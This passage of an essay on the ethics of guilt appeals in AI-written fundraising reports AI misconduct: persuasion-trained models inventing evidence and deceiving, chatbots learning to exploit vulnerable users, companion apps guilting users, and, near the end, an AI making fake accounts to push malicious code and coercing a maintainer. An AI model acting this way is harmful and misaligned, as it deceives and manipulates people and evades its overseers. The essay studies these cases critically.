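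The truthful guilt appeal needs the same scrutiny. A charity might send it because the gap in the budget is a good reason for Ruth to consider giving again, or because guilt raised the response rate by a percentage point. Ruth reads the same words in both cases, but the charity's reason will show in what it does next, for instance if it learns that her work hours were cut and the appeal no longer fits her situation.

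### Pressure that hides nothing

Suppose the agent writes to Ruth every Monday and admits why: "We'll keep reminding you, because people often give so that we'll stop." The agent makes no false claims and is open about its aim and method, so this can't be manipulation on the hidden-influence account. Baron could still call it manipulation, and so could Klenk, because the message does nothing to show Ruth why breakfast clubs deserve her money.

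Noggle's 1996 account is hard to apply here because Ruth's beliefs are true and her irritation is reasonable, so it is unclear which lever the agent has moved to the wrong place. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Mistake Account, that manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets them to act against their own judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

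The Chicago experiment on doorstep fundraising raises a problem for the Mistake Account. In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, people who give to avoid the discomfort of refusing are choosing the better option for themselves, not acting out of weakness. If the model is right, many of these donors made no mistake once they had opened the door, but the fundraiser still left them worse off by knocking. On the Mistake Account that isn't manipulation, so either the account is too narrow or the visit was objectionable for some other reason.

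I find the second answer more plausible for the Monday emails too.

Ruth can object that the agent ignores her wish to be left alone and makes her worse off to get money she doesn't want to give. The UK code's ban on undue pressure covers that complaint without mentioning manipulation. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. Barnhill has suggested that we needn't agree on a definition of manipulation in practical ethics, and can instead ask which feature of the influence bothers us and whether it is really a problem. This is good advice for fundraisers, who can check an email for false claims, exaggerated blame, secret inferences and unwelcome persistence.

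Moral blackmail is harder to detect because the guilt it causes may be justified. Ordinary emotional blackmail relies on a threat. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by Klenk, gives the example of a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat the meal or he will hurt himself. A moral blackmailer instead arranges matters so that the target would do wrong by refusing. A charity with ample reserves might decide to close Callum's club unless Ruth and a few others restart their gifts by Friday, and email them to say so. The deadline would be real, and Ruth might have reason to feel guilty if she let it pass, but the charity would have created that reason to use it against her. If the charity truly had no other money, the same email would be a warning that she might be glad to have. To tell the two cases apart, she would need to know what else the charity could have done.

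Some philosophers think that a good enough cause can justify manipulation. The usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, manipulation is always presumed wrong but can be justified when nothing less objectionable would prevent a great harm. Feeding hungry children may be a good enough cause, but a fundraiser can't use this defence if an honest message would raise about as much, and nobody has shown that manipulative guilt appeals raise more than message A would.

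### Whose intention counts when an AI writes the message?

On Noggle's 1996 account, whether Ruth was manipulated depends on what the sender thought she ought to feel. A human fundraiser who wrote message D would have had a view about that, even if he never shared it. If an AI agent wrote the message, the question may have no clear answer, because the agent may have learned from thousands of replies that mentioning babies and deadlines brings in gifts, without having anything that corresponds to a view about what Ruth should feel.

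If manipulation requires a human sort of intention, an agent without one can't manipulate anybody, and a charity could escape the charge by having a machine write its worst emails. But if we drop intention altogether, an honest mistake that upsets Ruth might count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several positions in between. Some philosophers say machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert an influence that is merely like manipulation. Others would blame designers who took too little care to prevent it.

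Human cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require conscious intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives relatives extravagant gifts when she thinks they have neglected her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and that seems to be their purpose, but Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Baron also argues that a manipulator may only be aiming to get her way and be reckless about how she does it, perhaps without realising it. If Joan can manipulate people without knowing it, an AI agent's lack of a conscious plan doesn't show that its appeals to guilt aren't manipulative.

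Sometimes an agent's behaviour looks very much like a plan. An agent might write in its working notes that a deadline would increase the response, find no deadline in the charity's database, and still write "closes at midnight tonight" in its message to Ruth. It would be hard to deny that the agent set out to mislead her, whether or not it is conscious. But an agent may keep no such notes, and any notes it does keep may not describe what produced the message.

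#### Can the principal's intention stand in?

The charity is the agent's principal, so its intentions are an obvious substitute. That substitution works well if the director orders false deadlines, or if she notices them in the records, likes the income and lets them continue. If she tells the agent to raise as much as possible and never looks at what it sends, she doesn't intend message D, but she is reckless in roughly Baron's sense.

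The substitute fails when the director is careful. Suppose she forbids false claims, tests the agent and reads a sample of its emails every week, and it still sends Ruth message D. Then no human intended to mislead Ruth or was reckless about it, but Ruth has still read the same lies and may have restarted her gift because of them. So the principal's intention is a better guide to whom we should blame than to whether Ruth was manipulated. Klenk also separates these questions, since his account covers manipulative action but leaves open what it is to *be* manipulated.

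#### Can the training target stand in?

A developer may train an agent, or a charity may adjust one, to maximise donations received within a week. That target doesn't measure whether an email is true or shows donors any reason to give. This seems to match the indifference Klenk describes. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that we should pay more attention to what manipulators fail to care about than to what they are trying to do, and that approach is much easier to apply to software. He also warns, in Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, that generative AI increases the risk of manipulation by people who mean no harm.

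But a system's target can differ from what it has learned. The model underneath the agent may have had extensive training in honesty before the charity used it, and may refuse to invent a deadline even when doing so would raise more money. A charity could also reward its agent for accuracy, measure accuracy badly, and end up with an agent that words its exaggerations carefully. Many agents have only written instructions from the charity, with no further training. The target is a reason for suspicion, but someone still has to look at how the agent behaves.

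Klenk's definition of manipulation suggests a test, since it depends on whether the sender would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. A charity can give the agent Ruth's record repeatedly, changing one fact each time. The record might show that a breakfast costs £2 instead of 50p, that another donor has already replaced her £10, or that she lost hours at work. If the agent's claims and tone change to match, it is responding to the reasons Ruth actually has. If it still tells her that a child went without when the record shows that no breakfast was lost, it is indifferent to those reasons.

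Noggle thought that people could seldom know whether a stranger was acting manipulatively, because they would need to know what he believed, what he thought appropriate and what effect he expected to have. He concluded that people should examine their own intentions instead. An AI agent may not be able to do that reliably, but a charity can easily test it by having it write the same email a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a human fundraiser. The agent might behave better if it recognises a test, so the charity should also check a random sample of the emails it actually sends against the records the agent had when it wrote them.

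## Does it matter morally that the one asking is a machine?

Suppose the charity has a volunteer, Daniel, who writes to about thirty lapsed donors every Tuesday evening. He sends Ruth message C, which tells her that a child went without breakfast because she stopped giving. Now suppose the agent sends her the same message instead. Both emails are wrong because neither sender knows whether any child missed breakfast. Many people would still mind the agent's email more. Objections to the agent being a machine are weaker than objections to how it chooses its words and recipients.

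### Who may blame Ruth?

A person can deserve blame without everybody being entitled to blame her. If Ruth's brother has never given a penny to charity, she can fairly tell him to keep quiet about her £10, even if she was wrong to cancel it. Philosophers say he lacks standing to blame her. Yaure, in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter*, discusses three widely recognised conditions for standing: the wrong must be the blamer's business, and the blamer must be neither hypocritical about it nor complicit in it. Many people would add that the blamer must also belong to the moral community, the group whose members can make moral demands of one another and be held to them.

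Daniel probably has the standing to ask. If Ruth asks what he gives, he can tell her. The agent has no money and has never had to choose between feeding a stranger and paying its own rent, so it has never failed to give. It might have kept the money too, but Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, argues that people lose standing only through actual hypocrisy, not because they would have done the same in the other person's place.

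The agent can't be accused of failing to give, but only because nobody can ask it for anything. Fritz and Miller (2021) discuss two explanations of why hypocrites lack standing. On the moral equality account, a hypocrite implicitly denies that people are moral equals, because he exempts himself from a demand he makes of others. On the rival account, he lacks standing because he isn't committed enough to the standard he invokes. The agent doesn't exempt itself unfairly, because it has nothing to give. But it demands something of Ruth that she could never demand of it, which may be why it seems wrong for a machine to tell her off.

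The best reply is that the agent isn't blaming anyone. A printed letter doesn't need standing, because the complaint in it belongs to the sender. If the agent only relays the charity's complaint, then the charity needs standing. Breakfast clubs are certainly its business, but if it had enough in reserve to feed the child and chose not to, it is complicit in the harm it blames on Ruth. A hungry child would have a stronger complaint, but no child or parent has made one, and the charity couldn't identify a child who might. If Daniel or the agent spoke for such a child, either would be relaying a complaint that nobody has made. The reply is weaker still if the agent came up with the accusation itself and nobody at the charity read it, because then even the charity hasn't complained.

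Another reply comes from Yaure's own view that the three conditions matter as a practical way of checking whether the blamer understands what was wrong. If so, Ruth should care more about whether the writer understood her cancellation than about what kind of thing the writer is. Neither the agent nor Daniel understood it, because neither knows that her employer cut her hours.

Some researchers want machines to criticise people more. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) draw on Confucian ethics to argue that a morally competent robot must be willing to object when people propose to break shared norms. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that an AI system's behaviour can show good or ill will, and that the system can be blameworthy for it. If they are right, some AI systems may have a place in the moral community. But Zhu and colleagues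 discuss how a robot should respond to what a person proposes to do, whereas Ruth had proposed nothing to the agent, which wrote to her uninvited to ask for money.

A machine can also rebuke people when it is at fault. Herrero and Concannon's *Toward a Framework for Responsible AI in Storytelling for Nonprofit Fundraising* describes how an early version of Microsoft's Bing Chat got facts wrong and then told a user who challenged it, "You have not been a good user."

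The objection about standing applies only to accusations. Nobody needs standing to tell Ruth how many breakfasts £10 buys.

### "It breaks my heart"

Message C doesn't mention the writer's feelings. Suppose Daniel and the agent each add, "It breaks my heart to think of it." Daniel has helped at one of the clubs and may mean it. Even if some AI systems have feelings, nobody at the charity has any reason to think the agent's sentence describes a real feeling.

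Human fundraisers also say such things without meaning them. A paid canvasser may feel nothing for the cause by her fortieth doorstep, and an actor in a charity's film may be paid to cry. The actor usually misleads nobody, because viewers know what actors do. The canvasser is more like an agent, but people on the doorstep tend to assume that she cares at least a little. If she doesn't, her line is a small lie, and her employer shouldn't have scripted it. So the comparison gives charities a reason to stop canvassers from saying it and doesn't justify letting agents say it.

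Ruth might also read the agent's sentence as a convention, like "yours sincerely", since she knows an AI wrote it. Then it wouldn't deceive her, but it probably wouldn't persuade her either.

If she did believe it, she would think that refusing hurt the writer as well as the child, and she could feel guilty about both. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, already make this kind of appeal. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The most common tactic was to make the user feel that they were leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, as in this one: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

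A charity can easily avoid this by having its agent report the feelings of people who have them. For example, the agent could say that a teacher was upset when the club ran out of food, if she was and doesn't mind donors knowing. The need for sincerity is therefore a reason to forbid certain sentences, but not to stop machines from asking.

### An accusation that nobody chose

Daniel has to type the sentence himself. He knows that it accuses Ruth, and he may be ashamed of it and delete it. An agent that keeps whichever wordings bring in money can arrive at the same sentence without anyone choosing it.

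Appeals that blamed the reader had an average effect of only 0.08 in Peng and colleagues' review, but an agent that tests many messages is looking for the best one. As a rough illustration, suppose that different wordings of an accusation vary a quarter as much as the results in that review did, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of twenty wordings would then typically have an effect of about 0.3, nearly four times the average. The agent would need a lot of donors to be sure which wording was best, but a company that writes to donors for hundreds of charities has enough people to test on.

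Experiments on AI models show that this kind of selection can quickly make their tactics worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as prosecutors in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court, with another model as the juror. The researchers rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for how far they moved the juror towards a conviction, and checked their arguments for eleven objectionable tactics, such as false promises, threats and invented evidence. After training, the prosecutors used over 25% more of these tactics per case. Against a juror who started out sceptical, they went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to more than six. They also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

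Telling a model to be honest may not be enough to keep it honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and explicitly instructed them to stay truthful. Even so, a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

The Old Bailey experiment did not include guilt among its eleven tactics, and both experiments used simulated audiences. With real donors, an agent might learn to avoid guilt. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter* (2026) analysed conversations in which one person asked another for a charitable donation. When the persuader never used guilt, 56.0% of the conversations led to a donation, compared with 45.9% when guilt came up early and 15.6% when it came up late. Only the rate for late guilt was clearly different from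 the rate for no guilt. Persuaders may have turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing, which would explain much of the gap. Still, an agent rewarded for donations would have no reason to keep using guilt if it didn't work.

Charities have also long tested letters against each other and kept whichever raised the most money. But a person had to write each letter, and somebody had to be willing to sign it. A charity that uses an agent has to restore that human check deliberately. Wei and colleagues got the best results by combining three measures: telling the model which tactics were acceptable, training it on a few clean examples, and penalising it for objectionable tactics. Making the model better at spotting invented claims didn't reliably help alone. Training had also made the models worse at recognising their own inventions, so a charity can't rely on its agent to check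 its own emails.

This is a better objection than the ones about standing and sincerity, but it applies only to agents that learn from donations without such limits. An agent restricted to messages the charity has approved is no more likely than Daniel to drift towards accusation.

### Finding the people it works on

Most donors might ignore message C, while a few would be very upset by it. An agent could learn to send it only to those few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained to win approval from simulated people seeking something like therapy. Some of them were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and gave it good ratings for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what it knew about them. It encouraged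 their habits and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

That would be hard for a charity to notice. If its agent sent an exploitative email to one donor in fifty, a staff member who read 50 random emails would have a 36% chance of seeing none of them. She would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. She would do better to read more of the emails sent to people who are recently bereaved, very old or unusually quick to reply, if the charity knows who they are.

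Researchers are already building donation systems that estimate each donor's personality. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a program that raises money for Save the Children from simulated donors. After each exchange, the program updates 81 numbers that represent the donor's personality, then chooses one of 27 persuasive strategies. It earns a reward when the donor agrees to give, earns more for a larger donation, and loses some if the donor later backs out.

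Penalizing the program when donors back out might teach it not to push people into promises they will regret, or it might teach the program to make them feel unable to go back on their word. The reward does not depend on whether donors can afford the gift.

Loneliness, grief and confusion can each make a person easier for an agent to raise money from. A widower who answers every email because nobody else writes to him may keep giving so that the conversation continues. He might give most around the anniversary of his wife's death, a pattern the agent could detect without any record of her death. If he has begun to lose his memory, he may give on Monday and be just as willing on Wednesday because he has forgotten the first gift. The agent could seek out people like him without being told to, because they would be among its best donors.

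The effect of tailoring is easy to exaggerate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes live debates in which an AI did better than human opponents when it had a little personal information about the person it was debating. It also describes research in which political messages aimed at particular kinds of people worked no better than good general ones. People also exploit the lonely without software, and Daniel would probably notice from a few emails that the widower lives alone.

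The best reply is that the agent could use the same information to protect the widower. Daniel may not know that he already gave on Monday, but the agent has the record. A charity could have the agent stop asking after a second gift in a week, avoid contacting people for some months after a bereavement, and pass anyone who seems confused to a member of staff. These limits would lose the charity some money, so an agent rewarded only for donations is unlikely to learn them.

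### Knowing when to stop

A human fundraiser can often tell when she is hurting someone, and usually finds it unpleasant to continue. She may also hold back when no rule tells her to. Herrero and Concannon report that during the Covid-19 pandemic, an arts fundraiser dropped a planned campaign asking people to leave money in their wills, although a law firm had agreed to sponsor it. It didn't seem the right time, with the death rate constantly in the news. Another launched no appeals because "it just never felt appropriate".

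An agent that reads only text can't see Ruth's face, so it can't tell whether she wrote "I can't at the moment" as a polite brush-off or in tears. It also won't lie awake afterwards, as Daniel would, wondering whether it upset her.

But human restraint isn't very dependable. The fundraisers who sent Olive Cooke hundreds of letters never saw her face either, and a canvasser with a target to meet may press on despite what she sees. An agent needn't have a target, and it doesn't get desperate at the end of a bad shift. The charity can have it ask once and treat any hesitation as a refusal, which few human fundraisers would manage every time.

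The companion apps give some evidence that this is possible. The sixth app that De Freitas and colleagues tested, a wellness app called Flourish, didn't manipulate the user in any of its 200 replies. The worst of the others, PolyBuzz, did so in 59% of its replies. Flourish's owner is legally committed to public benefit, and at the time of the test Flourish was the only one of the six apps that didn't sell premium extras. So an AI can let people go politely, at least when its owner doesn't lose much money by it. Charities don't seek profit, but they still have a financial reason to want donations like Ruth's £10.

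### Is it easier to say no to a machine?

If refusing a machine is easier than refusing a person, message C might do less harm when it comes from the agent. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on whether people obey robots. In one, people doing a tedious computer task protested significantly more when a robot ran the experiment than when a human did. But others found that people complied more when a robot used emotional language instead of logic, or coercive language instead of offers of reward. So a machine's reproach may still influence people.

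De Freitas and colleagues tested something closer to a guilt appeal. They had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Those who got a friendly goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. Those who were told that Jessie existed solely for them and needed them stayed for another 42 seconds and sent 0.93 more messages.

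Guilt didn't explain the difference. People who wrote more after a manipulative reply often did so because they were angry. In the reply that worked best, Jessie didn't reproach them but said there was one more thing to tell them before they left. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, mostly out of curiosity. The researchers had expected guilt to matter little after such a short acquaintance. Ruth has supported her charity for three years, so an accusation made in its name might affect her more.

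Even so, many people were considerate towards software that pressed them to stay. Of those who answered a manipulative reply, 43% were polite, and about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie pleaded not to be left alone, one person replied, "You take care of yourself too". If people feel they owe a chatbot good manners, they may find it harder to refuse one than they expect. But half a minute of extra politeness is much less to give than £10 a month, so we can't infer from it that they would give money.

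The experiment Dadic has registered should provide better evidence. The team, at the University of Bern, plans to have about 520 people earn money and then decide how much to donate, using an online form, a chatbot or a live chat with a person. Participants will know which they are dealing with. The team expects people to give most to the person, less to the chatbot and least through the form. It will also record who presses a button to skip the conversation, and how soon.

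Ruth may also be less wary of the agent than she would be of Daniel, as Talhelm's readers seemed to be of AI fundraisers. If so, she might find it easier to refuse but be slower to ask whether its accusation is true.

### Who owes Ruth an apology?

If Daniel sends message C and Ruth complains, he can apologise, and so can the charity. If the agent sends it, the charity could blame the vendor's software, the vendor could blame the charity's settings, and the model's developer could say it never intended this use.

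Some philosophers think this kind of shuffling reflects a real gap in responsibility. Nickel, and later Green and Michel, treat a chatbot as a proxy, so any claim it makes is really a claim by the people or companies behind it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this fails for advanced chatbots that keep learning after people buy them. Someone who tells you something owes you, in particular, the truth or an explanation. But if a home assistant wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, it seems odd to resent Amazon, which warned you that the device would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that we should either extend our idea of responsibility to some chatbots or admit that we don't know what they are doing when they seem to speak.

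The gap is much smaller in Ruth's case. She didn't buy the agent, and nobody warned her that it might invent a hungry child while it learned. It wrote in the charity's name to raise money for it. Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions, such as ordering chocolate through Alexa, where Amazon owes the customer the chocolate. Asking for a donation is much more like such a transaction than like chatting about the weather. So even if its staff took every reasonable care, the charity owes Ruth a correction and an apology, and her money back if she gave because of the email.

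The vendor shares the blame if it rewarded the agent only for donations, or sold it without a way for staff to check its claims. The developer is also to blame if it knew that its model tended to invent facts under this sort of pressure and didn't tell its customers. Neither company's blame reduces the charity's. If the vendor's fault affects fifty charities, it should fix the agent for all of them instead of waiting for each one to complain.

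*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found no sign, in its studies of harm caused by AI, that people blame the machine and forget about its makers, as some worry they will. People who blamed the AI system also blamed its developers more. If Altehenger and colleagues are correct about ill will in machines, they may have been right to blame both, but only the people and companies can pay Ruth back.

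The agent's version has no author who can regret it. Daniel might read Ruth's reply, see what he did and write differently from then on. The charity can change the agent's instructions and prevent the same mistake in every later email. That may protect more donors, but Ruth might still prefer to hear from someone who is sorry.

### What it costs not to ask

If the charity decides that all this is too much trouble and switches the agent off, nobody complains, because the children who lose by the decision never hear about it.

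Some invented figures illustrate the loss. The agent would have sent message A, which is honest and accuses nobody, to 10,000 lapsed donors. If 3% had resumed giving £10 a month for a year, they would have given £36,000. After paying £20,000 for the agent, the charity could have bought 32,000 breakfasts, enough for about 170 children for a school year. The loss would be smaller if some of those donors would have come back anyway, or if the agent's emails drove others away. But AI-written appeals have done better than human ones in some experiments, including those by Caffier and colleagues, so the charity can't assume the loss is zero.

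The people an appeal is meant to help can also have an interest in how the charity makes it. Hilborn Charity eNews' *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, an excerpt from the Rogare report on AI, gives the example of Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that used AI in December 2022 to create pictures of people in need so that it didn't have to photograph real ones. The charity argued that this protected their dignity. The report raises the question of whether this solved the ethical problem or created new ones, since donors may feel deceived by a picture of someone who doesn't exist. But a charity that refused to use AI on principle would have to keep asking poor families to pose for photographs.

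None of this justifies message C, because the charity can feed the same children by sending message A. It also doesn't justify an agent that seeks out lonely and confused people, because the charity would have to count their losses too. It is a reason not to give up honest requests just because a machine would write them, unless a person could make them instead. Daniel would need more than six years to reach all 10,000 donors at thirty emails every Tuesday.

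## What may an agent say when it speaks for one person?

The charity's agent knows Ruth only from its records. Her brother Mark has known her all her life, and his personal agent can read years of their messages. If he needs £600 for dental surgery, his agent can ask her for it in his name. It can also write to his friends, press his landlord to fix a broken boiler or argue with an airline over a refund. Unlike the charity, Mark has a real claim on some of those his agent contacts.

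### Landlords, airlines and friends

Suppose a tenant's boiler has been off for eleven days and the landlord has ignored three messages. Landlords in England generally have to keep the heating working, so this one has fallen short, and guilt would be warranted. The agent can write, "You promised to send someone last Monday, and the bedroom is 13 degrees. Please send them today." This is a guilt appeal with both parts, and there is nothing wrong with it. The agent may repeat it every morning, because the landlord can stop the messages by mending the boiler. Daily messages to a donor would be an imposition, because the donor owes the charity nothing.

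The airline may owe Mark money too, but the employee who reads his complaint probably didn't cancel the flight. If the agent tells her that she ruined his daughter's birthday, she may feel guilty about something she had no part in. The agent should blame the company and ask her only for what she can do, such as passing the claim to a manager.

Mark's friends don't owe him £600, but one who promised to contribute may owe him something smaller. It is fair to tell a friend who has forgotten, "You said you'd put in £50, and I booked the surgery because of it." If Mark hides his disappointment, his friend has no chance to put things right.

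Guilt can also damage a friendship. Because people feel guiltier towards those close to them, Mark's friends are easier to pressure than a charity's donors, and they find it harder to avoid further appeals. Ruth can unsubscribe from the charity, but a friend who gives £50 resentfully may start avoiding Mark, and he may never find out why.

### What human advocates may do

Lawyers are allowed to be one-sided when they speak for a client, and so are patient advocates, who help people get treatment or dispute a medical bill. A lawyer doesn't have to point out the weaknesses in her client's claim, and a patient advocate can describe a family's hardship to a hospital without mentioning that other families are worse off.

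Advocates who speak for one person still have duties to the other side. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to knowingly tell a third person something false about an important fact, or to use tactics whose only real purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone. Solicitors in England must not mislead others or take unfair advantage of them. Likewise, a patient advocate may not invent a diagnosis to get a bill reduced.

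An agent could reasonably follow the lawyers' rules when dealing with the airline, but it should be more restrained with Ruth. One-sided argument does less harm when the other side also has a lawyer or a judge will hear both sides, and Ruth has neither. The American rules also tolerate some bluffing about what a client would settle for because negotiators expect it, but Ruth doesn't expect her brother to bluff about how much he needs.

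Mark's agent should be loyal to him, and he may take risks with his own money and friendships. But he has no right to let it deceive Ruth or exploit her secrets. If she once told him she felt she had neglected their father before he died, the agent could find that message and see how well it would work. She confided in her brother for comfort, and using what she said to get £600 would betray her even if every word of the appeal were true.

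A useful first test is whether Mark could fairly say the same thing to Ruth's face. The agent also needs a limit on how often it asks, because Mark would say it once and see how she took it, while an agent could send a polite reminder every day for a year. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing its interests. That seems about right for the airline, but it doesn't settle how hard an agent may press a sister.

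### Pleas for medical costs

People who are ill, or caring for someone who is, often have little energy to write a good appeal. Larry Zhiming Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite more than 900 medical fundraising stories from GoFundMe, according to Marquette University's *How AI can help — and hurt — when people fundraise*. The new versions were 37% shorter. Text-analysis software rated them 10.5% more emotional and 16% more likely to use goal-directed language about money, but 15.4% less authentic, meaning they showed fewer signs of spontaneous, imperfect writing.

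These word counts don't show that the new stories would have raised more money, and "more emotional" could cover gratitude as well as reproach. Xu then ran an experiment with 601 people. *When Transparency Is Costly* (Xu, 2024) reports that AI-written stories aroused about as much empathy as human ones until readers learned that AI was involved, which reduced both empathy and giving. Marquette University puts the fall in donations at 22.5%. *To believe or not to believe?*, a paper on the same research, adds that readers also trusted the appeals less, both intellectually and emotionally.

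Mark's friends already know that his jaw hurts, so they have less reason than these strangers to suspect fraud. But they might be more offended that he had software write to them.

Liu's advice to open with sadness and end with caring comes from *Building Persuasive Stories with Emotion Sequences* (Knight, Liu and Kornish, 2025), a study of 14,114 medical appeals on GoFundMe, about 10% of which had reached their goal. The researchers used software to label each half of every appeal as sad, fearful, caring or neutral, giving 16 possible sequences. Appeals that went from sadness to caring raised about 23% more of their goal than otherwise similar appeals.

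That figure could be misleading, because people with supportive friends may both write warmer endings and raise more money. The results for fear illustrate the problem. Appeals that opened neutrally and ended in fear raised about 65% less, although only a few dozen of the 14,114 ended that way. But when the team rewrote other appeals to follow the same pattern, readers found them more persuasive than the originals. Perhaps people write fearful endings when they already have good reason to expect failure.

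For the rewriting experiment, the team took 40 appeals and assigned ten to each of four sequences. Ordinary people rewrote them alone, ChatGPT rewrote them alone, and people rewrote them with ChatGPT's draft in front of them. Readers then rated the originals and the new versions from 1 to 10. These are the changes for the ten appeals rewritten to go from sadness to caring:

| Who rewrote the appeal | How moved readers were | How likely they were to donate |
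| --- | --- | --- |
| A person alone | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| ChatGPT alone | +0.75 | +0.73 |
| A person with ChatGPT's draft | +0.70 | +0.50 |

People working alone made the appeals worse, so Mark may well do better with his agent's help. But some of the versions ChatGPT wrote alone had added or dropped important facts. When the team excluded the versions that readers had flagged for this, ChatGPT's advantage shrank, and it no longer had a statistically significant effect on how moved readers were. The versions that a person had worked on with ChatGPT kept their advantage. So Mark should read what his agent writes about his jaw before anyone else does.

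Nobody gave money in the rewriting experiment, and the main analysis didn't measure guilt. In a follow-up, about two-thirds of the benefit of moving from sadness to caring came from readers identifying more with the person in need.

Dube (2025), in *Persuasion Through AI-Enhanced Communication*, registered a more direct test, in which 360 people play the dictator game. One player receives money and decides how much to share with another, who has no say in the amount. In some rounds the second player can't send a message, in some he writes his own plea, and in some a chatbot helps him write it. The trial was due to end in October 2026, but its registry entry lists no results. The team also plans to compare the wording of the messages, which could show whether people reproach the other player more or less when a chatbot helps.

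### An AI fundraiser of one's own

My AIngel lets people train a personal AI fundraiser. It is free to join and runs on Anthropic's Claude. A user gives the AI a story about a cause, then shares it on websites and social media, where visitors can ask it questions. One of these AIs, Genesis, greets visitors with this message: "Ask me anything about the causes I care for." The company says 85% of each donation reaches the charity.

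An individual fundraiser could also build their own agent. UK Fundraising reports that Ben Cohen created an AI called Zosia, with its own email and Twitter accounts, to raise £2,000 for Dogs for Good alongside his London Marathon run. Zosia described its task as "convincing strangers on the internet to trust a machine with no face".

Zosia sought out strangers, who can scroll past an appeal. My AIngel encourages users to send links to their friends on WhatsApp, and a friend who opens one and leaves without giving may feel that she is refusing the user rather than the AI. If the AI then reproaches her for it, the user has pressured her without seeing what the AI said. The user should be able to read those conversations, provided the AI tells visitors that he can.

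### "Remind her what I did for her"

Three years ago Ruth had an operation, and Mark took a week's unpaid leave to look after her. When he asks her for the £600, she says she'll think about it. She hasn't told him her employer cut her hours. After four days he tells his agent, "Remind her what I did when she had her operation. Then she'll pay."

The agent could obey and write, "When you had your operation, I took a week off without pay to look after you. I never asked for anything back. Now I need £600, and you're still thinking about it." All of this is true. Mark knows his sister far better than the agent does, and perhaps they always talk like this. But he offered that week as a gift, and the message makes it sound like a loan she hasn't repaid. It is also harsher than what he asked for, because he wanted a reminder and the agent added the reproach about never asking for anything back.

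An agent softening the message might write, "I know money may be tight, so no pressure, but could you help with the £600? You know I'd do the same for you." That is kinder, but if the agent doesn't tell Mark about the change, he will think Ruth has read his original words. She may thank him for not bringing up the operation, and he won't know what she means. A hint can also be harder to answer than a plain reminder. Ruth could dispute an open claim that she owes him for the week, but "I'd do the same for you" gives her nothing to dispute.

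If the agent checks with Mark first, it can ask, "Do you think she owes you for that week? And do you know whether she can afford £600?" Answering takes him half a minute, and he may realise that he doesn't know. Reading the message also gives him a chance to be ashamed of it. If he approves it, the reproach is his own, and most of the worries about whether a machine has the standing to reproach her, or can do so sincerely, no longer apply. But people use agents to avoid interruptions, and Mark would soon switch off one that queried every message, so it should save its questions for messages that draw on a relationship.

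Refusing makes sense if Mark never took the week off, or if Ruth has already said no and asked him to drop it. It is heavy-handed as a first response to a true reminder between two adults. The agent would be replacing his idea of how families should behave with its own, and he could quickly write the message himself, probably in a worse temper. If the agent does refuse, it must tell him so that he doesn't think the message was sent.

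The agent should check with Mark, then send the message he approves only once, and only if it is true. It might suggest leaving out the favour, because even "you don't owe me anything for that week" would remind Ruth of it. A better draft is "I need the surgery this month and I'm £600 short. Can you help with any of it? If you can't, just tell me." That makes it easier for Ruth to explain about her hours, which would help them both more than £600 she can't spare.

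### Pressure that nobody asked for

Mark told his agent to bring up the favour, but an agent may also start pressing people on its own because pressure seems likely to get the job done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to press a software maintainer outside the test into accepting malicious code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model's complaint to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Nobody was harmed, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays of the test the model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would hurt real people.

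The complaint about fairness is a small guilt appeal, since it implies that the maintainer has treated someone badly. The post in which an agent accused a volunteer programmer of prejudice in February 2026 was a much larger one. Anthropic (2026) describes it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision to reject the agent's code.

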